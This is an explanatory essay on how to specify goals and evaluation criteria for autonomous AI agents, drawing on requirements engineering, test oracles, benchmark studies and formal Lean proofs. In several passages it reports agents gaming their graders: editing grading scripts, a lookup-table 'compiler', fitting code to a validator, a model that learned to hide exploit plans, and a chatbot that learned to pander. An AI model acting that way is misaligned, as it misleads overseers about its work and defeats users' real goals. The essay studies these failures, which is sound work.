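# Specifying goals and evaluation criteria for autonomous AI agents

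## What must be settled before an agent can work alone

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Most current agents combine a large language model with software that lets it run commands, edit files and use other programs. Companies now leave them to work for hours or days at a time. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 such agents eight hours per program to speed up 32 programs, most of them scientific. Before the agents started, the researchers had to decide which computation the agent had to preserve, which parts of the run counted towards the time, which files it could change, and how they would judge the program it handed in.

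A person who gives work to a colleague can leave most of the goal unstated, because the colleague will ask questions or notice when the request has stopped making sense. An agent working overnight has only its instructions, what it learned in training, and some signal of how well it is doing. Specifying its goal therefore means deciding both what it should achieve and how to tell whether it has. Part of that work resembles writing software requirements, but much of it concerns older questions about what counts as evidence and what a number measures.

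### From intention to feedback

Suppose a company has a program that runs every night. It reads the day's orders and payments, matches them, and writes the tables that finance and warehouse staff open in the morning. The run takes four hours, and the company tells an agent to make the program faster without changing its results. Seven links connect what the company wants to what the agent learns about its own progress, and any of them can break.

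The *intended goal* is what the person or organisation wants, whether or not anyone has put it into words. The company may want the tables ready by six in the morning, or it may want a smaller computing bill. If nobody has decided which, an agent could meet the deadline by renting four times as many machines, which halves the running time but doubles the bill.

The *goal statement* is the words, formula or code in which the company gives the goal to the agent. "Faster without changing its results" is a vague one, because it leaves unclear whether the results include the order of the rows, the last decimal place, or the log that an auditor reads once a year. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, a guide to its coding agent, contrasts the weak goal "Improve performance" with a strong one that names a response time, the benchmark for measuring it and the tests that must still pass. The guide recommends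 stating six things: the outcome, the evidence that will prove it, what must not get worse, which files and tools the agent may use, how it should choose its next attempt, and when it should give up and report.

The *success condition* is the state of the world that counts as reaching the goal. For the company, it might be that the program finishes within two hours on the existing machine, on any night's data, with every table identical to what the old program would have written. A success condition can allow more than one right answer. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday digital tasks, breaks each user's request into 7.6 conditions on average, and quite different outcomes can meet them all. The usual mistake is leaving out a requirement. If the old program could resume after a power cut and the company forgot to list that, a new program that cannot resume still meets the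 condition.

*Evidence* is what someone consults to find out whether the condition holds. The company cannot check every future night, so it uses the output files and timings from ten past ones. If none of the ten fell at the end of a month, when the accounts close, the evidence doesn't show whether the condition holds on the nights that matter most. The agent's own report is even weaker evidence. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, separates the record of what an agent did and wrote from the outcome. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

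*Measurement* turns the evidence into a score. Liu and colleagues use this rule:

r = C × max(0, 1 − T/B)

B is the running time of the original program and T that of the new one. C is 1 if the new program passes every correctness check and 0 if it fails any. Cutting the nightly run from four hours to two scores 0.5, and cutting it to one hour scores 0.75, so the second halving adds only half as much as the first. A program that finishes in a minute with one wrong table scores 0. The score also depends on when timing starts. If the company starts timing only after the data has loaded, an agent can raise its score by moving work into the loading step while the staff wait as long as before. Timings also vary between runs. When Liu and colleagues timed the unmodified programs against their own baselines, the apparent speedups ranged from 0.923 to 1.017, so a measured gain of one per cent may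 not be real. A score's validity (whether it measures what people take it to measure) is separate from its reliability (whether repeated measurements agree).

An *evaluation criterion* is the rule for judging an attempt. It consists of a success condition, the evidence consulted and a way of scoring it. The *grader* is the program, set of tests, AI judge or person that applies the rule. The company's grader might be a script that runs the new program and compares its tables with the old ones. If the script sits in a folder the agent can edit, the agent can change the script instead of the program. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, reports models doing this kind of thing. Graders can also be unfair to the agent. Anthropic describes a widely used test suite in which a task can require a script without specifying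 where to save it, while the tests check for it in one particular place.

The last thing to settle is the *feedback signal*, the score or comment that the agent receives during training or during the work. The agents in *Accelerate Bench* could run a public test as often as they liked. It reported whether the program built, whether its output was correct and how long it took, but kept the checking code hidden. A separate verifier later scored the program on inputs that were typically new to the agent. A test kept from the agent like this, to check whether a gain is real, is a *held-out test*. The company has to strike a similar balance, because a bare "fail" doesn't help the agent find one wrong row in ten million, while a full list of mismatches from the final test lets it patch those rows one by one without fixing the underlying fault.

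At some point in this chain, the company has replaced what it wants with something it can measure. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended goal, as matching tables on ten nights stand in for unchanged results on every night. *Reward hacking* is scoring well on the criterion by means that defeat the intended goal. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a blatant case from a test in which agents had to build large programs from scratch. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a lookup table of the test inputs. Usage of the term varies. METR applies it to cheating in evaluations where the agent receives no reward, reasoning that the habit probably comes from training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves it for exploits of a reward or measurement mechanism and uses "specification gaming" for the broader case, in which an agent satisfies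 the literal objective without achieving its purpose.

In a well-known early example, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game, using the game's score as a proxy for finishing the race. The agent circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets repeatedly, and scored about 20 per cent higher than human players without completing the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) attributed this result to the use of "imperfect but easily measured proxies".

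### Instructing, training and accepting

The company can use its criterion to instruct an agent, to train one, or to decide whether to accept the finished work.

When a criterion is part of an agent's instructions, the agent reads it and uses it to decide what to do. After each round of work, OpenAI's coding agent compares its goal with the test results and benchmark output, then continues or stops.

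In *reinforcement learning*, by contrast, an agent attempts tasks many times and a grader gives each attempt a number, the *reward*. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal parameters so that the choices behind high-scoring attempts become more likely. The agent doesn't need to see the grading criterion. It learns to repeat whatever scored well, including what scored well by accident. It won't necessarily pursue reward after training ends, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist on distinguishing the training criterion, the later instruction and the objective that best describes the agent's behaviour.

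Acceptance is a single decision at the end: does the new program replace the old one tonight?

A criterion that does one of these jobs well can do another badly. Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, show this for instruction and acceptance. They asked one agent to write a brief on the economics of fast chargers for electric cars and gave a second agent a rubric, a list of conditions for judging the brief. "Cover demand charges" is a good instruction to a writer but nearly useless as a rule for a grader, which can pass the brief because it has a paragraph on demand charges. So the rubric required a figure in dollars per kilowatt or a share of operating cost. It also required a charging company's profit or loss to come from its annual or quarterly filing. The first draft failed both requirements. The grader also rejected the second draft, which cited a press release the company had filed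 with the regulator, although that source would have satisfied the original task.

The gap between criteria for accepting work and criteria for training an agent is wider. Comparing tables from ten nights may be a reasonable way to check the work of an engineer who was trying to preserve the results anyway. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) cites the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that tests can show the presence of errors but not their absence, and adds that this matters more once the tests define the reward, because agents then learn to pass the tests instead of preserving the behaviour. AI judges raise a similar problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) notes that the same automatic verdicts can be used for benchmarking and training, but that treating fallible verdicts as true rewards can bias what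 the agent learns. If a judge wrongly passes one attempt in twenty, a benchmark score will be somewhat too high, but training on those verdicts will also reinforce the cause of the wrong passes if they share one.

A sensible reward can also be an incomplete acceptance rule. The formula for r works as a reward because it gives some credit for every minute saved. But if a correct program saves three per cent and scores 0.03, the company still has to decide whether that is worth the trouble of switching.

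Whether an agent has cheated depends on what the program is for. In *PERFOPT-Bench*, another test of agents that speed up software, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) caught an agent studying how the validator exercised the program and then fitting the code to those conditions. They refused to count the speedup, but they concede that tailoring a program to one fixed workload can be sound engineering. It may suit a company that will only ever run its own data, but it shouldn't count in a benchmark meant to measure general skill.

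### How precise is precise enough

No criterion captures everything its author cares about, and it doesn't have to. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, a criterion is defective if any of the highest-scoring courses of action open to the agent is unacceptable by the human standard. Disagreement between the two standards is harmless by itself. For example, a criterion that doubles every true value and adds ten still ranks the courses in the same order.

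Their set of options is fixed, but in practice it depends on what the agent can find. For example, there might be three ways to speed up the nightly program. Rewriting a slow sort saves 30 per cent of the time, running independent steps side by side saves 50 per cent, and dropping the step that merges late payments saves 70 per cent. The tables still match without that step because no late payments came in on the ten test nights. A weak agent finds only the first two options and takes the second, and the company is very pleased with the result. The same criterion leads a stronger agent, which also finds the third option, to choose a program that will corrupt the accounts.

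A criterion is precise enough when the agent can't find a way to defeat the intended goal and still outscore acceptable work. What it can find depends partly on *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard and how widely an agent or a training process searches for higher scores. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) points out that in reinforcement learning, when the specification is slightly wrong, a poor algorithm may land closer to the intended result than a very good one, because only the good one can find the intricate wrong solution. The company can respond by tightening the criterion, for instance by adding nights with late payments to the evidence, or by limiting the agent's options. An agent with permission to change only the build settings can't drop the merging step, however hard it searches.

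Evidence is mixed on whether stronger agents always need tighter criteria. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four environments with flawed rewards and found that more capable agents often earned more of the proxy reward and less of the true one. Sometimes the true reward dropped suddenly once capability passed a threshold. Zhao and colleagues subtracted each language-model agent's pass rate on held-out tests from its pass rate on visible ones. The gap was smaller for stronger models, though it never reached zero and more search didn't reliably close it. Part of the gap is probably incompetence, since an agent that tries but fails to make its features work together also fails the held-out tests. But stronger language models are also better at working out what a vague request means, which the boat agent could not do.

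An agent that understands a request may still not do what the user intended. METR asked OpenAI's model o3 ten times whether its plan to exploit a task's scoring fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. The company can't assume that a capable agent will fill the gaps in a loosely stated goal sensibly, because it may instead exploit them to score points.

### A right criterion and a wrong lesson

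An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its evaluation criterion is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, it shared the space with a bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow that bot. When the researchers swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving. The reward was correct throughout, but the agent had learned to follow its partner, which during training also meant visiting the spheres in the correct order.

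We can tell the two failures apart by checking how the criterion scores the bad behaviour. The boat agent's circling earned a high score, so the criterion was wrong and this was a specification failure. The sphere agent's wandering earned a negative score, so the fault lay in what the agent had learned. The two failures need different remedies. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, agents trained on short games kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone, when they should have been collecting apples. Training on longer games, which included stretches without monsters, fixed this without any change to the reward.

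*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two failures can also occur together. A bad result therefore doesn't by itself show its cause. If the company's grader gives full marks to a program that loses late payments, the problem is one of goal specification, and the company should rewrite the criterion. If the grader marks that program down and the agent keeps producing it, the problem is in the agent's training or in how it carries out the work, and rewording the goal may not help.

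## How a goal for an agent differs from a software specification

Software engineers are used to rewriting a criterion so that it excludes a bad program. For about five decades they have held that a specification should come before the code, and they have learned a lot about how specifications go wrong. The company with the nightly program can borrow their methods if setting a goal for an agent is the same job, but otherwise it needs to know where those methods stop working.

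### What a specification has to do

In the 1990s the computer scientists Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out how a specification relates to what a customer wants. A *requirement* describes something the customer wants to be true in the world. A *specification* describes what the machine must do at its boundary with the world, using only inputs it can detect and outputs it can produce. *Domain properties* link the two. They are facts that hold whether or not anyone builds the machine. A specification is good enough when

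W, S ⊢ R

W stands for the facts about the world, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from W and S together.

Suppose the company decides that what matters is the morning deadline:

- R: the tables are ready by 6 a.m.
- W: the last input file arrives by 4 a.m.
- S: the program starts when the last file arrives and finishes in under two hours.

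A program that meets S starts by four and finishes before six, so R follows. The old four-hour run could finish as late as eight. S doesn't guarantee R without W, because even a fast program can finish late if its files arrive late.

Suppose that on the first working day of each month the bank sends its payment file at 4:40. The program runs for an hour and fifty minutes, as specified, and finishes at 6:30. The program has no bug, but W was false. The company can change S to require a run time under 80 minutes, or change the world by persuading the bank to send the file sooner.

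The specification S leaves out most of what the company cares about, because the program can detect a file in a folder but not whether anyone can use the tables. Easterbrook's draft textbook chapter *What are requirements?* (2004) gives the example of a door that should open only for authorised people. The lock can't detect who is authorised, so its specification refers to a password instead. This works in an office where people keep their passwords private, but not in a care home where residents share passwords because they can't remember them, even though the lock still meets its specification.

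Even the word "ready" needs explaining. Jackson and Zave call such an explanation a *designation*, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page defines as an informal description of what a basic formal term means in the environment. "Ready" could mean that the program has written the tables, or that the finance team's reporting tool has loaded them twenty minutes later. Somebody has to find out how the finance team works and decide, because no proof can settle the question.

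### Checking the program and checking the problem

*Verification* is checking that a product meets its specification, and *validation* is checking that the specification meets the need. Easterbrook divides each into two steps. To verify, the company checks that the program satisfies S, and then that W and S imply R. To validate, it asks whether it has found all the requirements that matter, and whether its beliefs about the world are true.

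A computer could in principle carry out both verification steps if the statements were precise enough. Validation, in Easterbrook's view, is always subjective, because two people may disagree about what is true or what anyone needs. This claim seems too strong for W, since a year of arrival logs would settle most arguments about when the bank sends its file, though not about when it will send it next year. The claim fits R better, because no log can show whether finance needs the tables at six or could wait until seven.

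An aircraft accident shows how software can pass verification but fail validation. Aircraft must not engage reverse thrust in flight, but control software can't directly sense that a plane is moving on a runway. A standard solution uses sensors that pulse when the wheels turn, assuming that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. In Warsaw in September 1993, a Lufthansa plane touched down very lightly on a wet runway, and reverse thrust would not engage. The plane overran the runway and two people died. The failure to engage reverse thrust was a major cause among several, and testing the software against its specification would not have found the problem.

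### How does anyone know the right output?

Even in the simplest kind of verification, running a program on some input, a tester needs a way to tell whether the output is right. Testers call the procedure that decides this an *oracle*, and the difficulty of finding one the *oracle problem*.

In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues treat an oracle as a rule D that accepts or rejects a program's behaviour, perhaps only for some inputs. They compare D with an ideal rule G, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer. D is sound if everything it accepts is right (D(a) ⇒ G(a) for any behaviour a), and complete if it accepts everything that is right (G(a) ⇒ D(a)). They add that nobody can know G except in the most trivial cases, so a tester can rarely establish either property by comparing D with G directly.

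Their survey covers 694 publications from 1978 to 2012. In 317, the oracle came from a formal specification. In another 245, it came from something else, such as an earlier version of the program, and in 76 it was a check for obvious failures such as crashes. The remaining 56 dealt with cases where there is no automatic oracle and a person usually has to judge. These numbers don't reflect ordinary practice because working programmers often write no specification, as Barr and colleagues point out.

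The company's comparison with the old tables is a derived oracle. If the old program has always rounded refunds wrongly, the comparison will pass a new program that repeats the mistake and fail one that corrects it. That is a flaw only if the company wanted correct results rather than unchanged ones. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, calls oracles "heuristic devices", tools that help people decide but sometimes lead them to the wrong decision. Such a comparison is also not always possible. An agent writing a new market analysis, for example, has no earlier correct version to match.

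Software engineers dealt with false assumptions, unstated needs and fallible graders long before they had agents, so any difference between a goal for an agent and a software specification must come from something else.

### Gaps in the specification

One proposed difference is that a human programmer uses a shared understanding of a specification's purpose to fill its gaps, while an optimising agent may exploit those gaps.

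Logically, a goal for an agent is no different from a software specification. If W and S imply R, then any program that satisfies S will meet R, even if whoever wrote it doesn't care about R. A complete specification would leave an agent nothing to exploit. But real specifications are never complete, and human programmers have been filling the gaps. The company never wrote "do not drop late payments" because its programmers didn't need to be told. The same omission may do more harm when an agent does the work.

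The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference, describes an AI system that exploited weaknesses in the scoring of its programming work. When the developer trained it not to plan such exploits, it learned to hide its plans. The assumption that an agent will read a goal charitably is a claim about the world, so it belongs in W, and the company needs evidence for it as it does for any other claim in W.

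An agent can also change W, the domain properties that are supposed to hold whatever the machine does. For example, an agent with access to the company's scheduling system could move the cut-off for payments, which the company had treated as fixed, from midnight to ten in the evening. The files would arrive earlier and the tables would be ready by six, but two hours of payments would be missing until the next day. Ordinary software alters its surroundings too, but mostly through outputs that somebody designed. With an agent, the permissions it holds determine which facts stay fixed.

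### Means that nobody foresaw

A good software specification leaves the method open, so even if a company can't foresee how an agent will reach its goal, that alone doesn't distinguish the goal from a specification. Requirements engineers try to remove *implementation bias*, which occurs when a statement of the problem needlessly favours one design. They also accept that a customer can have good reasons to prescribe the method. For example, "write it in Java" is a legitimate requirement if the only people available to maintain the program know Java.

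Checking a solution that nobody expected is harder. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests written for one particular change can reject other correct solutions. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a guide to testing autonomous military systems, argues that testers who can't see how a system makes decisions can't infer how it will behave in untested conditions. It also calls for methods to tell "brilliance from blunders", which is difficult when the system does something no expert would have done.

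Leaving the means open is an old practice, but it makes checking harder when the agent does the work itself. If the agent hands over a program, the company can read the code, test it on payments from a thousand past nights and reject it if necessary. If the agent matches the payments every night, there is no fixed program to check, and each run may go differently. Small error rates also add up across steps. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, give the example of an agent that is right nine times in ten at each of four steps, and so gets all four right only about 66 per cent of the time. They recommend monitoring the separate steps as well as the final result.

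### A specification that trains the agent

An error in an ordinary specification produces a wrong program. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* notes that when agents generate code from a specification, its errors spread to every version they generate. But fixing this is straightforward, since people can correct the specification and generate the code again.

A faulty criterion is harder to fix once it has served as the reward in training, because correcting it does not change agents that have already learned from it. The developer has to train them again, and in the meantime they may have applied what they learned to other tasks. The *Singapore Consensus* gives the example of a chatbot whose developer trains it to say things that users approve of. The chatbot learns to pander to each user's opinions, although nobody specified that.

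W, S ⊢ R has no equivalent of this, because a finished program doesn't change in response to the rule that judges it. The nearest thing in ordinary software is a team of programmers whose bonuses depend on a test suite, and engineers would treat that as a management problem. This is the clearest of the four proposed differences, but it applies in fewer cases than it seems to, since it doesn't arise when a company only gives a finished agent one night's work.

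### Success in the world, and by degrees

In Jackson and Zave's model, software, like an agent, succeeds by changing something in the world, not just by matching its specification. For requirements, Zave writes, the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". Agents' work may differ in that much of it can be better or worse by degrees, whereas a test gives only a pass or a fail.

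Tests and human judgement can diverge even in software, where one would expect tests to do well. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports on an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet that attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects without seeing the tests. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed all the tests on 38 per cent of its attempts, but when researchers reviewed 15 of its changes by hand, none was fit to merge as it stood.

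Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one still got the core function wrong. The researchers estimated that each of the four would take an average of 26 minutes to fix. The sample is tiny, and METR's staff did the reviewing, not the projects' maintainers.

METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a stronger test. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified takes real problem reports from open-source projects and grades solutions with automated tests. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three of these projects. The changes came from five models and covered 95 problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

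The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only about 68 per cent of them. METR used this rate as a baseline, so a model with 34 per cent of its changes approved would get an adjusted score of 34/68, or 50 per cent. On this scale, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the automated grader's, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The reasons for rejection ranged from poor style to breaking other code and failing to fix the reported problem.

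The result doesn't show that the agents couldn't produce mergeable work. They had one attempt each, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and tries again. METR also thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so today's gap may be quite different. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks.

Some of the gap was therefore an ordinary failure to state requirements. A project that wants its naming conventions followed can say so in the goal statement. But the 68 per cent figure is a problem for replacing the tests with human judgement. The maintainers' decision is more valid because it is closer to what the projects want, but it isn't very reliable. When the reviewers scored how close a change was to being mergeable, about 85 per cent of the human changes got at least 80 out of 100, so much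 of the disagreement seems to be about how good a change must be to merge.

### Why this might still be ordinary engineering

Many engineers would say that none of this calls for a new discipline, and they have a strong case. Requirements engineering never assumed that customers know what they want. Easterbrook tells students that every problem statement will be imperfect and should not be treated as fixed, and that delivering a system changes the problem it was meant to solve. Requirements engineers try to reduce the risk from missed requirements to a tolerable level, at a cost the project can justify. Porter and colleagues hold that autonomy changes how well the standard testing techniques work at each step, but not the basic steps themselves. Testers still identify the system's tasks, the measurable outcomes, the conditions that affect those outcomes, and the test cases that support conclusions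 about untested ones.

This is right about the procedure, but somebody still has to judge whether the requirements and the assumed facts, such as when the bank sends its files, are correct. Knowing how to write specifications isn't enough for that. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a review of research, concludes that validating requirements depends heavily on knowledge of the area where people will use the system.

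*Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) describes a practice in which the specification is the source of truth, and people generate code from it or check code against it. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) goes further, arguing that engineers should review the specification instead of the code because an agent can always rewrite the code.

Spec-driven development has spread quickly. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public code repositories, nearly all of them first added in 2025 or later. The study also drew on interviews with 21 practitioners and an analysis of online discussions. Practitioners reported that agents behaved more reliably with a specification to follow, which is good evidence that written goals help. They also reported doing more planning and review. Many put implementation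 details into their specifications, which may help agents but makes the documents go out of date. They described checking code against the specification mainly when they finished a change, not over time.

The evidence for the benefits comes from what people said, since no one can tell from the repositories whether the finished software met anyone's needs. Reviewing the specification instead of the code still requires validation, because the reviewer has to decide whether the specification describes the intended behaviour correctly and completely. Benthall and Clark argue that once people have specified a goal well, a smaller and simpler system can often do the job in place of a large language model. If so, companies will tend to use general-purpose agents for the work whose goals they haven't managed to specify.

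The most ambitious proposal is "guaranteed safe AI" (Dalrymple et al., 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*), which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system satisfies the safety specification according to the world model. This is close to Jackson and Zave's scheme, with the world model as W and the safety specification as R.

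Such a proof would cover every route the agent could take within the model, including routes nobody had thought of, so it would address both exploited gaps and unforeseen means. The specification would only have to exclude unacceptable effects, not describe everything the company wants. People would also have to write down their assumptions, so others could challenge them.

One reader who discussed *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, argued that the specification won't capture everything people care about, so most ways of satisfying it might still be highly undesirable. Another doubted the value of a guarantee that depends on the world model. Both objections concern validation, and they are stronger for some tasks than for others. The company could feasibly model file permissions to prove that an agent can't write outside one folder, but to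 prove that no supplier will be paid late, it would need a model of the bank, the suppliers and its own finance staff.

### The claim about epistemology and measurement

Some people claim that specifying goals for agents draws more on epistemology (the study of what can be known, and from what evidence) and measurement theory (the study of what numbers represent) than on software engineering. As a claim about academic disciplines, this is hard to test, because requirements engineering, a part of software engineering, has always included validation, which is largely a matter of evidence. The *Singapore Consensus* lists the science of measurement as a separate research need because current assessments of AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. This shows that experts see a problem with measurement, but not that it is larger than the software engineering problem.

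A testable version of the claim concerns where wrong verdicts come from. When a grader passes bad work or fails good work, the test is whether the verdict would still have been wrong if the grader had implemented its written criterion perfectly and the agent had been unable to touch anything outside its task. If so, the fault lay in the requirement, the assumed facts, the evidence or the score, and the case supports the claim. If not, better code or tighter permissions would have prevented the error, and the case counts against the claim.

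The agent that drops late payments supports the claim, because it passes on all ten test nights even with a perfect comparison script. An agent that edits the comparison script is evidence against it. METR's maintainers rejected changes that had passed their tests. As far as anyone reported, those tests worked as written, so most of these cases also support the claim, although clearer instructions might have prevented some of them. The claim holds if errors that pass a working test account for most of the serious errors once agents are capable and the stakes are real. It should be weakest where W is almost empty, as in mathematics, where a computer can check a complete proof without using any facts about the world.

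## When a computer can check success completely: mathematical proof

If an agent's task is to prove a theorem, a computer can check every step of the proof, however long or strange, and will almost never make a mistake, though the theorem itself may be the wrong one to prove.

### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof spells out every step, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People used to write such proofs by hand. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI had generated 13 million lines in 11 days.

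Most mathematicians who do this work use Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says the main reason to choose Lean is its shared library, Mathlib. According to Hales, Mathlib holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, from more than 700 contributors.

An example on Lean's website proves that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. To state this, the example defines a number n as prime if n is greater than 1 and no number strictly between 1 and n divides it. The proof is written as instructions from which Lean builds a full chain of logical steps. A small program called the *kernel* then checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

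A proof may also rest on *axioms*, which the kernel accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones, one of which allows a proof to pick an element from any nonempty collection. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so if an agent added "assume the theorem is true" as an axiom, that axiom would appear in the list.

The kernel can't check whether a definition matches what people mean by the word. Suppose someone leaves "greater than 1" out of the definition of a prime. Then 1 counts as prime, because it has no divisor strictly between 1 and itself. The theorem that every whole number greater than 1 has a prime divisor becomes trivial, since 1 divides everything. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the proof would show nothing about primes in the usual sense.

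Kernels are software, so they can have bugs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that powerful AI models led to a short spike in bug discoveries in 2026, and that some people wondered whether an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving its theorem. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. The usual protection is to run several checkers written by different programmers, in the hope that they don't share a bug. Breitner wrote a checker called con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, given the usual assumptions of set theory.

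### Seventeen million lines, and the few that matter

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the points where it equals 0), which are closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof on 20 November 2026, having found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read nonstop at one line a second.

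The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib. Dozens of people reported that the code compiled. To check that it proved the right theorem, the community wrote a separate file containing only the statement, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code matched it. Several checkers then accepted an exported copy of the proof. The copy can't run commands, so malicious code in the original files couldn't have affected the checkers. The company with the nightly program lacked this protection when its comparison script was in a folder that the agent could edit.

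*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on the three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations behind them. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that con-leche checked the exported proof, about 62 gigabytes, in three and a quarter minutes on a large machine.

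On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran six kernels on it, and all six accepted it. The proof was more than 200 times shorter than in the first release, but the text of its theorem statements was identical, so anyone who had already read them had almost nothing new to read.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib is one line of code, which amounts to this:

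Every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part 1/2, unless s is a negative even integer or s = 1.

The release also proves four related theorems. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page that explains the statements clause by clause, counts nineteen lines for all five statements. Every clause needs a reason, and the clause about even numbers is there because the statement would be false without it, since ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 isn't 1/2.

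David Loeffler's first formal statement of the hypothesis left out the clause that excludes s = 1. In ordinary mathematics ζ has no value at 1, but in Lean a function must have a value everywhere. The version of ζ that Loeffler and Michael Stoll built for Mathlib, described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), gives about −0.977 there. If this arbitrary value had been 0, the statement without the clause would have been false for a reason that has nothing to do with primes. It took expert readers, the mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg, to notice the possible problem. Because the value isn't 0, the clause turned out to make no difference.

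A reader also has to trust the definitions that the theorem statement relies on, including that of ζ. The long and short proofs use different versions of Mathlib, and Artificial Wasteland reports that some lower-level definitions differ between them. Sutherland had not formally checked that the two are equivalent. This is unlikely to matter, but the same text can state a different theorem if the definitions behind it differ.

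None of these checks requires anyone to understand the proof. Two days after the release, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft explanation that still relied on thirteen hypotheses it didn't prove. Alpöge and Claude had achieved the goal if it was to find out whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but most of the work was still to come if the goal was for mathematicians to know why.

### Erdős problem 124

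The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. Number 124 is about writing whole numbers as sums. Choose some different bases, each at least 3, such as 3, 4 and 7. For each base, take a number whose digits in that base are all 0 or 1, and add the numbers up. For example, 30 = 13 + 16 + 1, because 13 is 111 in base 3, 16 is 100 in base 4, and 1 is 1 in base 7. Now suppose that the bases d₁, …, dᵣ satisfy

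1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1

as 3, 4 and 7 do, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Do such sums reach every sufficiently large whole number?

In November 2025 Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at the AI company Harmonic, gave this problem to the company's system Aristotle, which proved in Lean that the answer is yes. The mathematician Terence Tao observed that the result follows from a known theorem, Brown's criterion (quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*).

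The short proof starts with a list of the powers of all the bases in increasing order, with 1 appearing once for each base. By Brown's criterion, every whole number is a sum of entries from this list if each entry x is at most one more than the sum of the entries before it. For each base d, the powers smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these sums over all the bases gives at least x − 1, as the criterion requires.

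Erdős had asked a harder question in a 1996 paper with Burr, Graham and Li. In that version, each number must also end in at least k zeros in its own base, where k is 1 or more, and the bases must have no factor common to all of them. This removes all powers below dᵏ from the list, including the 1s. The sum of the remaining powers of d smaller than x is only guaranteed to be at least (x − dᵏ)/(d − 1), so the total across all the bases can fall short of x − 1 and the argument fails.

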